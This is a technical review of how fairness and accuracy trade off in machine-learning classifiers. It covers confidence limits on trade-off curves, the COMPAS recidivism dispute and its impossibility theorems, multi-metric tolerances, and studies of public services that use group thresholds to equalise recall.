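The upper limit on the curve follows from these margins. Model B has a measured accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.11. The lender allows a 2.5% chance of error for each, so it can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is at least 0.82 and the true gap is at most 0.20. The smallest attainable gap at an accuracy of 0.82 is therefore at most 0.20, because B achieves that. This holds even if B is badly trained, although bad training makes the limit higher than it needs to be.

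A limit of 0.20 is not much help to a lender hoping for 0.03. Hoeffding's inequality gives wide margins because it allows for the largest possible variation in decisions. The usual normal approximation instead uses the variation seen in the sample. It lowers B's upper limit to 0.15 at an accuracy of 0.83, but it can be unreliable in small samples. Taufiq and colleagues computed their intervals with both methods, as well as with Bernstein's inequality and with bootstrapping, which recalculates the metric on many random resamples of the data.

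The 95% applies to one model chosen without looking at the calibration data. A team that checks many values of λ and reports the most favourable one is more likely to be wrong, as is anyone who tests many models and picks the best.

### Why the lower limit needs an assumption

A single model can show that a gap is attainable, but not that a smaller gap is unattainable. To get a lower limit, Taufiq and colleagues subtract the sampling margin from the network's measured gap, then subtract Δ, the unknown difference between the network's true gap and the smallest gap attainable at the same accuracy.

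To estimate Δ, they train two ordinary penalty models with randomly chosen values of λ. If either model beats the single network's curve on the calibration data, they set Δ to the largest difference and lower the limit by that much. Otherwise they set Δ to zero. Including the two extra models, the method takes about a thirteenth of the computing time needed to train 40 separate models.

The check changed 2 of the 12 curves in the main results, both for the Adult dataset. Without the check, 25% of the separately trained models fell below the supposed lower limit on the selection-rate gap, and 54% fell below the one for equalized odds. With the check, no model fell below either limit. This fits the suspicion that a network misses better trade-offs if it can only move a threshold.

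Two extra models cannot guarantee that Δ is right, because they use the same kind of penalty as the single network and may miss the same models. Taufiq and colleagues prove that Δ becomes negligible as the training data grow. But the proof applies to a model with the smallest possible violation on the training data for its accuracy, and training with an approximate penalty may not find that model.

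They also tested the method on artificial data, where they could calculate the true curve. The single network matched it closely, and all four kinds of interval contained it. This was an easy test, because the data had only one feature and the best rules were thresholds on it.

### Sorting candidates

If the lender applies the method and finds that the smallest attainable gap at an accuracy of 0.83 is between 0.04 and 0.10, it can sort any candidate with that accuracy.

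| Candidate's gap | Position | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Above the upper limit | Clearly improvable: a model in this class can be fairer without being less accurate |
| 0.06 | Between the limits | Consistent with the best attainable |
| 0.03 | Below the lower limit | Unlikely to be attainable, so the lender should check the result |

These limits would give the lender its first real evidence that its original demand, a gap of 0.03 at an accuracy of 0.83, was too strict for this data and this class of model. If the lower limit had been 0.01, the lender would have had reason to keep searching.

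A candidate's scores contain sampling error too. Taufiq and colleagues therefore describe a stricter test, in which a model counts as improvable only if its highest plausible accuracy and smallest plausible gap still put it above the upper limit. The conclusion holds with 90% confidence, because the two 5% risks of error add up to 10%.

### Results on four datasets

The experiments used four datasets and held back a tenth of each for calibration.

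| Dataset | Size | Outcome to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | Reoffends | African American, all others |
| Adult | 48,842 people | Income above $50,000 | Men, women |
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs of celebrities | Is smiling | Men, women |
| Jigsaw | 107,106 online comments | Is toxic | Comments about men, about women |

The curves differed considerably between datasets. A gap near zero seemed much easier to reach on Jigsaw than on COMPAS. The selection-rate gap rose gradually with accuracy on Adult and COMPAS, but rose sharply on CelebA once accuracy passed 90%.

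Taufiq and colleagues then checked models from seven published or standard fairness methods against the intervals. Three are penalties that differ in how they approximate the gap. A fourth, KDE-fair, approximates the gap by estimating a smooth distribution of the scores. In adversarial training, a second network predicts each person's group from the main network's predictions, and the main network learns to make that difficult. The randomised threshold optimiser adjusts the decisions of a finished model. The seventh method is the reductions approach. The table shows the share of each method's models that were clearly improvable.

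| Method | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA | Jigsaw | All datasets and metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE-fair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| Separate models, same penalty as the single network | 0% | 2% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| Linear penalty | 18% | 40% | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| Reductions | 17% | 87% | not listed | not listed | 21% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 75% | 73% | 0% | 60% | 33% |
| Randomised threshold optimiser | 33% | 67% | 44% | 50% | 35% |
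| Adversarial training | 0% | 100% | 82% | 91% | 45% |

The four dataset columns show the selection-rate gap. The last column also covers equal opportunity and equalized odds, and its figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed tables. For the reductions approach, the column gives 21%, but the six detailed results average 55%. For the log-sigmoid penalty, it gives 33%, but the average is 53%. KDE-fair and the separate models are far ahead in both the column and the detailed tables, so their lead is more reliable than the exact percentages.

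Under the stricter test, the overall share fell from 45% to 20% for adversarial training and from 35% to 23% for the threshold optimiser. Sampling error could therefore explain much of why adversarial training appeared worse.

Overall, at most 3% of the models from any method fell below the lower limits, though the share reached 15% in single experiments. The single network also beat separate training in some cases. For equal opportunity on Jigsaw, 53% of the separately trained models could clearly be improved.

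### A dispute over the single network

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, got much worse results from the single-network method. They compared five methods by hypervolume, the area of the accuracy-fairness plot that a method's models dominate, where larger is better. The single network scored lowest on all four datasets, with 0.61 on CelebA, where the best method scored 0.82, and 0.65 on Adult, where the best scored 0.80. They note that such a network may have to be about twice as wide as an ordinary one to match separately trained models.

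On a second measure, which penalises a method for producing poor models, the single network ranked last only on COMPAS. Its scores also varied widely between runs. Sakata and Fukuchi's method did best on CelebA and Adult. It fits a separate scoring function for each group and applies a different threshold to each, and this direct use of group membership may explain part of its advantage.

If they are right, Taufiq and colleagues' upper limits are still valid but may be too high to be useful. The lower limits may be invalid, because the two extra models would not reveal a better trade-off that only a different kind of method can reach.

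### Limits for any model at all

The curve depends on the class of models, so a lender that finds a limit of 0.06 for logistic regression may do better with another algorithm. Some researchers have looked for limits that hold for every model, and *FACT* (2020) calculates one such frontier. Taufiq and colleagues found it uninformative on the Adult dataset, and none of the methods they tested reached even the version based on a particular trained model.

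*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, November 2026) describes a newer method that needs only each person's group and a soft label, which is the probability that the person has the outcome. If an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, even the best rule will be wrong about such applicants 30% of the time. Averaging these unavoidable errors gives the lowest error rate that any model can reach.

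To add fairness, Sharma and colleagues move the approval threshold in opposite directions for the two groups. For the selection-rate gap, the thresholds are

½ + λ/(2π₁) for group 1 and ½ − λ/(2π₀) for the other group

where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population. With groups of equal size and λ at 0.1, the rule approves members of group 1 whose chance of repaying is at least 0.6 and members of the other group from 0.4. The soft labels then give the expected error rate and the gap, and repeating this for other values of λ traces the curve without training a new model.

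In tests on artificial data, images and the Adult dataset, this curve was lower than the curves from all the competing methods except one, which calculates a different bound. The curve could give the lender a lower limit to compare with the upper limit from its own models. But it requires true probabilities, which are rarely available. For Adult, Sharma and colleagues estimated them with a logistic regression, so errors in that model carry over to the lower limit.

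A lender may also be legally unable to reach the floor. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) notes that US law prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex, and that the common interpretation also rules out separate models for different groups. Using thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 for different groups would explicitly base decisions on group membership.

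### Missing outcomes and missing group data

All these estimates treat the recorded outcomes as correct and complete. A lender does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its measured accuracy may be wrong for those applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives a method for testing whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the lender's current model on the frontier. If none would, the method constructs one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez have not yet applied the method to real data.

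They can estimate the frontier itself if they assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, those whose outcomes are known are like those whose outcomes are unknown. This assumption fails if loan officers acted on something they never wrote down, such as an impression from an interview.

Group membership is often missing as well. A team can guess it from other features, but Taufiq and colleagues found that the resulting intervals were very inaccurate when the guesses were less than 90% accurate. Their remedy needs a small sample with known groups, which in their tests was 50 records alongside 2,000 or more without group data. They use the small sample to calculate an interval for how much the guesses distort the fairness metric, use the large one to calculate an interval for the metric itself, and add the two. The combined interval is wider, but it contained the measured trade-offs.

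A lender that can still collect data has to decide whose data to collect. Fallah and colleagues studied this choice for a single linear model that serves two groups, measuring fairness as the difference between the groups' prediction errors. They found that limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so the model may favour a group its designers did not mean to favour. If the groups are similar, the lender should collect more records from the group with more weight in its objective and more varied features. If the features that predict default differ greatly between the groups, it should sample them about equally, unless it already knows how those features are distributed in each group.

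Someone who only wants to challenge one existing model may not need the whole curve. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) offers a test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, and *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) proposes a test that checks a model's fairness and usefulness together.

### Why "permissible" does not mean acceptable

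Taufiq and colleagues call the range between their limits "permissible". Gaps in this range are consistent with the best that this class of models can do on this data, but they are not necessarily acceptable.

The range also depends on the accuracy requirement, which someone has to choose. Among the lender's six candidates, raising the requirement from 0.83 to 0.85 increases the smallest gap from 0.06 to 0.11. A lender that wanted to defend a large gap could do so by requiring slightly more accuracy.

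The dataset can also be part of the problem. In the example of the two communities, the range is more lenient where the groups are further apart because of their history. A regulator that adopted such ranges as its standard would tolerate the largest gaps in the places with the most unequal past. The curve can show how much accuracy would be lost there under a stricter limit, but people may decide that the loss is acceptable, or that nobody should use a model for that decision.

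Another problem is that the interval widens when there are fewer calibration records, so more models count as permissible. A company that wanted its model to pass would therefore benefit from testing it on less data. An auditor who uses these intervals should set a minimum number of records for the smaller group before seeing any results.

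## How far several fairness measures can be met together: the COMPAS recidivism score

Limits on several metrics may each be attainable alone even though no model meets them all. A curve of accuracy against one fairness metric does not reveal such a conflict. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending.

### The 2016 dispute

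Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica's 2016 article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their arrests over the next two years. It counted any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, so a positive prediction is bad for the person, unlike a loan approval.

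| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High score, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| High score, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant about the same for both groups, as the similar precision figures show. Other critics of ProPublica made a related point about calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their group.

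If a high score added a year to a sentence, the difference in false positive rates would mean that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months longer than white defendants.

### Why both sides' figures could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends. The people whom the tool correctly labels high-risk make up p × TPR of the group, where TPR is the true positive rate. Those it wrongly labels high-risk make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision is the correct share of all high-risk labels:

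precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

The false positive rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives or no true positives.

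Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect: the scores are calibrated in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

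In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, p. If y is the average score of people who reoffend and x that of people who do not, then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. If two groups have the same x and y but base rates of 30% and 50%, then 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3 and 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

The COMPAS figures are less certain than the algebra. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had raised the overall recidivism rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova points out that the data record arrests rather than crimes, and cites figures showing that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the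 recorded base rates may differ more than the groups' behaviour does.

### From an impossibility to ranges

The impossibility results concern exact equality, but a team can allow small gaps. Suppose the base rates are 30% in group 1 and 50% in group 2, and a model finds 60% of the people who will reoffend in each. The identity then gives these combinations:

| Model | False positive rates | Precision | False positive gap | Precision gap |
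|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | 11.0% and 25.7% | 70% and 70% | 14.7 points | 0 |
| Equal false positive rates | 18% and 18% | 58.8% and 76.9% | 0 | 18.1 points |
| Compromise | 14% and 22% | 64.7% and 73.2% | 8 points | 8.4 points |

No model like these can meet a limit of zero on both gaps, but the compromise meets a limit of 9 points on each. A team has to test its limits together, because if it looked at each column separately, it would see that each gap can be zero and might wrongly promise zero on both.

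Better prediction makes tighter limits possible. If a new model still found 60% of reoffenders but had false positive rates of only 7% and 12%, both gaps would be 5 points or less. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive a general rule for scores that are calibrated over the whole population. A weighted sum of the calibration gaps and the differences in average score between people with the same outcome equals

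mean squared error × (group 2's share of reoffenders − its share of everyone else)

This is called the total unfairness budget. With two groups of equal size and base rates of 30% and 50%, group 2 makes up 62.5% of people who reoffend and 41.7% of people who do not, a difference of 0.208. A mean squared error of 0.20 then gives a budget of 0.042. If the score is calibrated in each group, the budget consists entirely of differences between the groups' average scores. For example, group 2's average could be 0.17 higher both among people who reoffend and among people who do not. Halving the mean squared error would halve that difference. A team still has to report each gap separately, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the sum.

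Giving the two groups the same overall average score also conflicts with calibration when their base rates differ. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), the difference in average scores plus the difference in calibration errors must be at least as large as the difference in base rates. If base rates differ by 20 points and a tool's average scores differ by only 9, its calibration errors must differ by at least 11.

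If COMPAS kept precision equal and lowered the Black false positive rate to the white level, it would miss about 70% of Black defendants who reoffend, instead of 28%. Chouldechova thought that letting precision differ may be better in some cases, and she found that allowing a difference of 5 to 12.5 percentage points made a wide range of error rates possible. With the counts above, precision would be about 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants if both groups had the error rates that ProPublica found for all defendants.

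### Possible on paper and possible in practice

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility results have made teams too pessimistic. They calculated how many combinations of error rates remain if each gap may be as large as γ. For gaps in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy, the share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that remains is

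4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

where d is the difference in base rates. With base rates of 30% and 50%, the share is 36% for a tolerance of 2 points and 75% for 5 points.

These shares are less encouraging than they sound, because the formula counts every pair of error rates equally. It includes the pairs produced by a coin flip, which treats both groups alike because it ignores the evidence. Half of the remaining pairs belong to models that do worse than random guessing.

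Bell and colleagues found no simple formula when they replaced accuracy with precision, so they counted combinations on a grid with steps of one percentage point. Across all base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. There were more combinations when precision was high and when both base rates were near 50%.

They then used five real datasets with 16 outcomes, such as loan default and exam results, and various groupings by sex, race, education or place. For each of 32 pairings of an outcome with a grouping, an optimisation program searched for a selection of people that kept all three gaps small. The program could get up to 70% of its selections right. It succeeded for at least one selection size in 29 of the 32 pairings.

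Whether a solution existed depended on the base rates themselves as well as the difference between them. For long journeys to work in New York, the overall base rate was 54% and racial groups differed by up to 21 points, but solutions existed when the program selected between 5% and 55% of people. For a German exam in Ukraine, the overall base rate was 11% and rural and urban pupils differed by 18 points, but there was no solution.

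However, the program had access to the true outcomes. Bell and colleagues reason that a model exists for any set the program finds, because a rule could list the people in it, but such a rule would be useless for new people. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object that Bell and colleagues assume a classifier can produce any labels on the test data. The 29 successes therefore show that a solution is arithmetically possible, but not that a team could train a model to achieve it.

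A model may also be unable to reach the compromise in the example, which requires it to find 60% of reoffenders with a false positive rate of 14% in group 1 and 22% in group 2. It may not separate reoffenders from others that well in either group.

Jiang and Dobriban start from a trained model instead. Each threshold on its score gives one pair of true and false positive rates for a group, and lowering the threshold raises both. These pairs form the ROC curve. Choosing at random between two thresholds gives the pairs on the straight line between their points on the curve, so the curve shows which pairs the team can get from this score. Their method searches both groups' reachable pairs for the most accurate combination that meets every limit.

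On COMPAS data and US census income data, the researchers approximately equalised selection rates, error rates and precision across groups, with an accuracy loss close to the smallest possible. This is better evidence that a compromise is feasible, but only for tools that are allowed to use group membership in their decisions. The calculation can also be unreliable when there are few records.

### Adjusting a finished model's scores

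Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, present MFOpt, a method designed to keep a full range of scores rather than a yes-or-no decision. It divides the scores into 50 bands and calculates, for each group, the probability of moving a person from one band to another. It makes as little change as possible while limiting three gaps between the groups: the share of people in each band (demographic parity), that share among people with the same outcome (equalized odds), and the proportion of people in each band who have the outcome (equal precision).

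The limit on precision makes the problem hard to solve. Hsu and colleagues rewrote it so that a standard optimisation program can find a solution and calculate how far it could be from the best one. They then set each limit at half the original model's gap and tested the adjusted scores on new data. These are three of the six tasks, all from census data for western US states:

| Task | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Precision gap | AUC |
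|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 0.060 → 0.032 | 0.068 → 0.058 | 0.373 → 0.205 | 0.718 → 0.718 |
| Travel time | 0.031 → 0.021 | 0.040 → 0.027 | 0.174 → 0.148 | 0.744 → 0.744 |
| Income | 0.017 → 0.013 | 0.036 → 0.023 | 0.199 → 0.151 | 0.891 → 0.890 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. AUC fell by less than 0.001 on all six tasks, and all three gaps narrowed on every task. But the precision gap fell by between 9% and 45%, less than the planned 50%.

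The small demographic parity gaps also need careful interpretation, because each is the largest difference in any one band, and an average band holds only 2% of people. If group 2's share were one point higher than group 1's in each of the top 25 bands, the reported gap would be 0.01, but a lender that approved everyone in those bands would have a selection-rate gap of 25 points. A team that makes yes-or-no decisions should therefore recalculate the gaps at its own threshold. Jiang and Dobriban report that their method did better than MFOpt on such decisions. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions differ from those of Kleinberg and colleagues and are not subject to the same strict conflict.

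### Comparing models by their distance from the ideal

Hsu and colleagues also propose a way to choose between models that a team might later have to make fairer. For each model, the team runs MFOpt with many combinations of limits and keeps the results on the trade-off frontier. Hsu and colleagues used seven values for each of the three limits, or 343 combinations. In one example on the insurance data, lowering AUC from 0.7434 to 0.7422 reduced the precision gap from 0.012 to 0.007 without increasing the other two gaps. No point on the frontier reduced the demographic parity gap by lowering only AUC.

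To compare two models, the team first removes the points whose AUC is too low. It then measures how far each remaining point is from the ideal of zero on all three gaps:

distance = √(demographic parity gap² + equalized odds gap² + precision gap²)

The chosen model is the one whose frontier comes closest to zero. Hsu and colleagues give no example, so suppose that only one point on each of two models' frontiers is accurate enough. At those points, model X has gaps of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.08, and model Y has gaps of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.12. Their distances from zero are 0.112 and 0.125, so X is chosen, although Y has smaller gaps on two of the three measures.

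The rule gives every gap the same weight, so the measure with the largest gaps can account for most of the distance. For the adjusted travel-time model in the table, the distance is 0.152, and the precision gap alone gives 0.148. A team could instead divide each gap by the largest value it allows. If the limits are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, the distances become 0.88 for X and 0.70 for Y, so Y ranks above X. As with any combined score, the team should also check each gap against its own limit.

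### One metric or several?

Many teams have responded to the impossibility results by choosing one fairness metric. A single metric gives regulators and developers a clear standard. Some metrics also do not suit the task. Chouldechova, for example, leaves out equal selection rates because they are hard to justify for predicting recidivism.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue for keeping several fairness metrics even when they conflict. Different metrics express different people's ideas of fairness, so dropping one leaves some people unrepresented. A single metric also captures only part of what fairness means, and developers who optimise for it may find ways to improve the number without making the model fairer. Dai and Xiao recommend setting a tolerance for each metric and recording whose values it reflects. They accept that a team should use the metric that best fits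 its task, but say that the people affected often disagree about which metric fits best.

Their claim that conflicting goals also make models more reliable on new data has less support, because much of the evidence comes from research on image recognition and privacy rather than fairness. They also cite Bell and colleagues to show that approximate fairness on several metrics is practical, but that study does not establish this.

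The evidence is better for at least measuring several gaps. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many fairness corrections mostly replaced one kind of unfairness with another. Hsu and colleagues tested an older correction designed to reduce differences in error rates. It lowered the equalized odds gap from 0.033 to 0.023, but the largest precision gap in any band rose from 0.15 to 0.41. Amsterdam found the same conflict outside criminal justice, in its welfare data.

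Using several metrics still requires choosing between them, because someone has to set the tolerance for each. In the example with base rates of 30% and 50%, if the groups' false positive rates may differ by up to 15 points and their precision by up to 1 point, only the equal-precision model of the three qualifies, which is the kind Northpointe defended. If false positive rates may differ by up to 1 point and precision by up to 19, only the model with equal false positive rates qualifies, which is closer to what ProPublica wanted.

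## Public services with limited places: studies that found little loss of accuracy

Many public services can help only a fixed number of people, unlike a court, which can label any number of defendants high-risk. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four settings with limited places. In each one, they greatly reduced the disparity between two groups with almost no loss of accuracy.

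| Setting | Outcome to predict | Places | Base rate | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Returns to jail within a year | 500 people | 12% | White, non-white |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Has a violation within a year | 500 properties | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School support, El Salvador | Does not return to school next year | 10,000 students | 25% | Students old for their grade, all others |
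| Advice on classroom fundraising, US | Misses its funding goal after four months | 1,000 projects | 24% | Poorer schools, all others |

The first three were projects with the local or national government. The fourth is an imagined service for DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for donations. DonorsChoose's data are public, so other researchers can repeat that analysis.

In every setting, a model ranks the candidates for help by risk, and the service takes the top k, where k is the number of places. Accuracy is the precision among those chosen. Choosing at random would give a precision equal to the base rate. The models roughly doubled that in three settings and more than quadrupled it in Johnson County.

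Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani measure fairness by recall, also called the true positive rate, which here is the share of people with the outcome who get a place. They chose it because these lists are used to give out help, so the main harm is missing someone who needs it. For a list that led to punishment, they would look at false positives instead.

An earlier project in Los Angeles shows the reason for dividing one group's recall by another's rather than subtracting. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes work to help the City Attorney's office pick 150 people for whom it would prepare social service plans in case they were arrested again. More than 18,000 people had a new case or jail booking in the six months of the test, so the list could cover less than 1% of them. Recall was 0.66% for white people and 0.81% for the best-served group. The difference is only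 0.15 percentage points, but it gave the best-served group a 23% better chance of a place.

### Re-dividing a list of 100

Suppose 200 people, 100 from each of two groups, will return to jail unless the county visits them, and the county can visit only 100 people. It first selects the 100 people with the highest scores, regardless of group. It then tries a separate score threshold for each group.

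| List | Places (group 1, group 2) | Correct choices | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 60, 40 | 42 + 28 = 70 | 42%, 28% | 70% |
| Group thresholds | 48, 52 | 34 + 34 = 68 | 34%, 34% | 68% |

To get the second list, the county drops the 12 lowest-scoring people from group 1's share, 8 of whom would have returned to jail. It adds the next 12 people from group 2, 6 of whom would have returned. Recall is now equal for the two groups, and the second list includes two fewer people who would have returned to jail.

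If the scores are calibrated, the first swaps barely reduce accuracy, because someone just above the threshold in group 1 and someone just below it in group 2 have nearly the same chance of returning to jail. Each further swap removes a person with a higher chance and adds one with a lower chance. The total loss of accuracy therefore depends on how many swaps the county needs and how quickly the chances fall as it moves down group 2's ranking.

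The Los Angeles team published a procedure for finding the division of places among groups. It sorts each group by score and calculates, for each person, the share of the group's known cases found up to that point in the list. It then merges the groups in order of that share and selects the first k people. For the next period, the service keeps the number of places per group rather than the thresholds, because scores drift and an old threshold could select too many people or too few.

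In Los Angeles, equalising recall lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, which meant three fewer correct choices out of 150. Keeping everyone on the original list and adding people from the under-served groups would instead have required 218 places.

### Did the fairer lists stay fair?

A division of places that equalises recall on past data may not equalise it on new data. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani therefore trained models on one period, used the next period to choose a model and divide the places, and tested the result on a third. They repeated this for 5 to 10 test periods in each setting.

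Without the adjustment, recall in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for others. The largest disparity was 250%, in El Salvador, but that figure is uncertain because it comes from only five test periods. With the adjustment, average precision changed by at most one percentage point in any setting. The p-values for the change were 0.84 in Johnson County, 0.47 in San Jose, 0.71 in El Salvador and 0.83 for DonorsChoose. The small size of the change is better evidence than the p-values, because high p-values do not prove that nothing was lost, especially with so few periods.

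Across the Johnson County test periods, dividing places according to the previous period's data kept recall nearly equal for Black and white people. Without this adjustment, the models' recall was 40 to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The results for Hispanic people, about 11% of the population studied, followed a similar pattern but varied much more.

The gaps for Hispanic people, a small group in the data, were larger when the researchers picked the best model for each group separately and combined the lists. This was probably because a model can do well on a small group by luck and then do worse the next time. When the researchers resampled the data to change the Hispanic share, the combined lists did about as well as a single model once that share passed 20%.

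### Choosing a fairer model was much less effective

The same researchers then compared group thresholds with other ways to reduce disparities on the same four problems. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) first tried choosing a fairer model from those they had already trained. They either set a maximum disparity and chose the most precise model within it, or set a maximum loss of precision and chose the fairest model within that limit.

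Both rules gave similar and mostly poor results. For DonorsChoose, the team could eliminate the disparity only by giving up nearly half the precision. In Johnson County, one group's recall was still 27% higher than the other's even after a large loss of precision. In San Jose, no version of either rule reduced the disparity.

Changing the training data or the training method was unreliable too.

| Setting | Removing the group attribute | Resampling the training data | Adding a fairness limit to training |
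|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | Slightly less fair | No fair result | Slightly fairer |
| San Jose | No effect | No fair result | Slightly fairer |
| El Salvador | Somewhat fairer, less precise | Fairer with many of the six strategies | Less fair |
| DonorsChoose | Somewhat fairer | Fairer with many of the six strategies | Slightly fairer |

The training limit probably failed because it equalised error rates at the model's ordinary decision threshold, not at the much higher threshold the service uses to fill a short list. Group thresholds, which directly determine who makes the list, improved fairness in all four settings, and in most they removed the disparity entirely, with a negligible loss of precision.

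For DonorsChoose, dividing the places differently would have achieved equal recall with almost no loss of precision. A team that looked only at the range observed across its trained models would have wrongly concluded that equal recall meant losing half the precision.

### From thousands of results to a few models

An agency still needs a good model to rank people within each group. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2022) describes how to choose one, using the example of an agency that can offer extra support to 100 foster children a month. The model predicts which children will have to move to another placement within six months.

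The agency trains hundreds of specifications, each a type of algorithm with particular settings, and tests them on several past periods. That produces thousands of results. To compare the specifications, it first has to combine each one's results over time, and the method can change the winner. Suppose two specifications have these precisions:

| Specification | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Plain average | Average with weights 1, 2, 3, 4 |
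|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.610 | 0.576 |

Q has the higher unweighted average, which is a reasonable guide if policies and practices have been stable. If they have changed, the agency should give recent periods more weight, and P then has the higher average. P would also rank higher if the agency penalised specifications whose results vary a lot. The agency could also count how often each specification comes close to the best result for the period.

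Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) used a similar process to select Johnson County's model, which they describe in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*. They tested models on every month from January 2013 to May 2018 and chose a random forest for its average precision and for how often it was among the best. Of the 100 people it ranked highest in the last test, 82 returned to jail within a year.

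Next, the child welfare agency plots precision against the recall disparity and uses the frontier to see how fair the most precise model is and how precise the fairest one is. Chor and colleagues doubt that people can agree in advance on a weight for each goal. They would rather show caseworkers, administrators and other stakeholders a short menu of real models, including some that are easier to explain. Given the results of Lamba and colleagues, the plot should also show each model with its places re-divided. Otherwise, fairness may appear to reduce precision far more than it does.

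Finally, the agency checks whether the most important features in the few remaining models make sense to caseworkers and whether the models list the same children. If the lists match, the choice between the models may be essentially arbitrary. If the lists differ, the agency can combine them, at least for a field trial. The foster care example is hypothetical, so it shows how the process would work but not whether agencies that follow it choose better models.

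### When equal recall becomes expensive

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani expected larger losses in settings where the data predict the outcome much less accurately for one group. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that in such settings there is no limit to how many times more people a service could have reached without the fairness rule.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who need help, and a service has 100 places. A model identifies the people in need perfectly in group 1 but does no better than chance in group 2. Without a fairness rule, the service gives every place to group 1 and reaches 100 people in need. Equal recall requires it to reach the same share of those in need in each group, so it must give about 9 places to group 1 and 91 to group 2. Nine in ten of group 2's places go to people who don't need help, and the service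 reaches only about 18 people who do. Giving each group half the places would reach 55.

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a milder rule. For each group, it counts only the people in need whom the service could have reached by giving that group all its places, which is 100 people in group 1 and 10 in group 2. To reach the same share of each total, the service must give each group 50 places, so it again reaches 55 people. Better data on group 2 might also help. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites research in which collecting more data improved both fairness and accuracy.

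The Johnson County data show a mild form of this problem. The 2025 follow-up found that the model distinguished between people about equally well in each racial group near the top of the ranking, but less well for Black people further down. Equalizing recall should therefore reduce accuracy only a little if the county visits the people at highest risk, and more if it visits people at lower risk. A field trial suggests that the county should focus on those at highest risk. Selection for outreach raised the share of this group who used the county's mental health services from 16% to about 27%, and the benefits were smaller or less consistent at lower risk. The trial also confirmed the risk ranking on new data, but it did not test group-specific thresholds.

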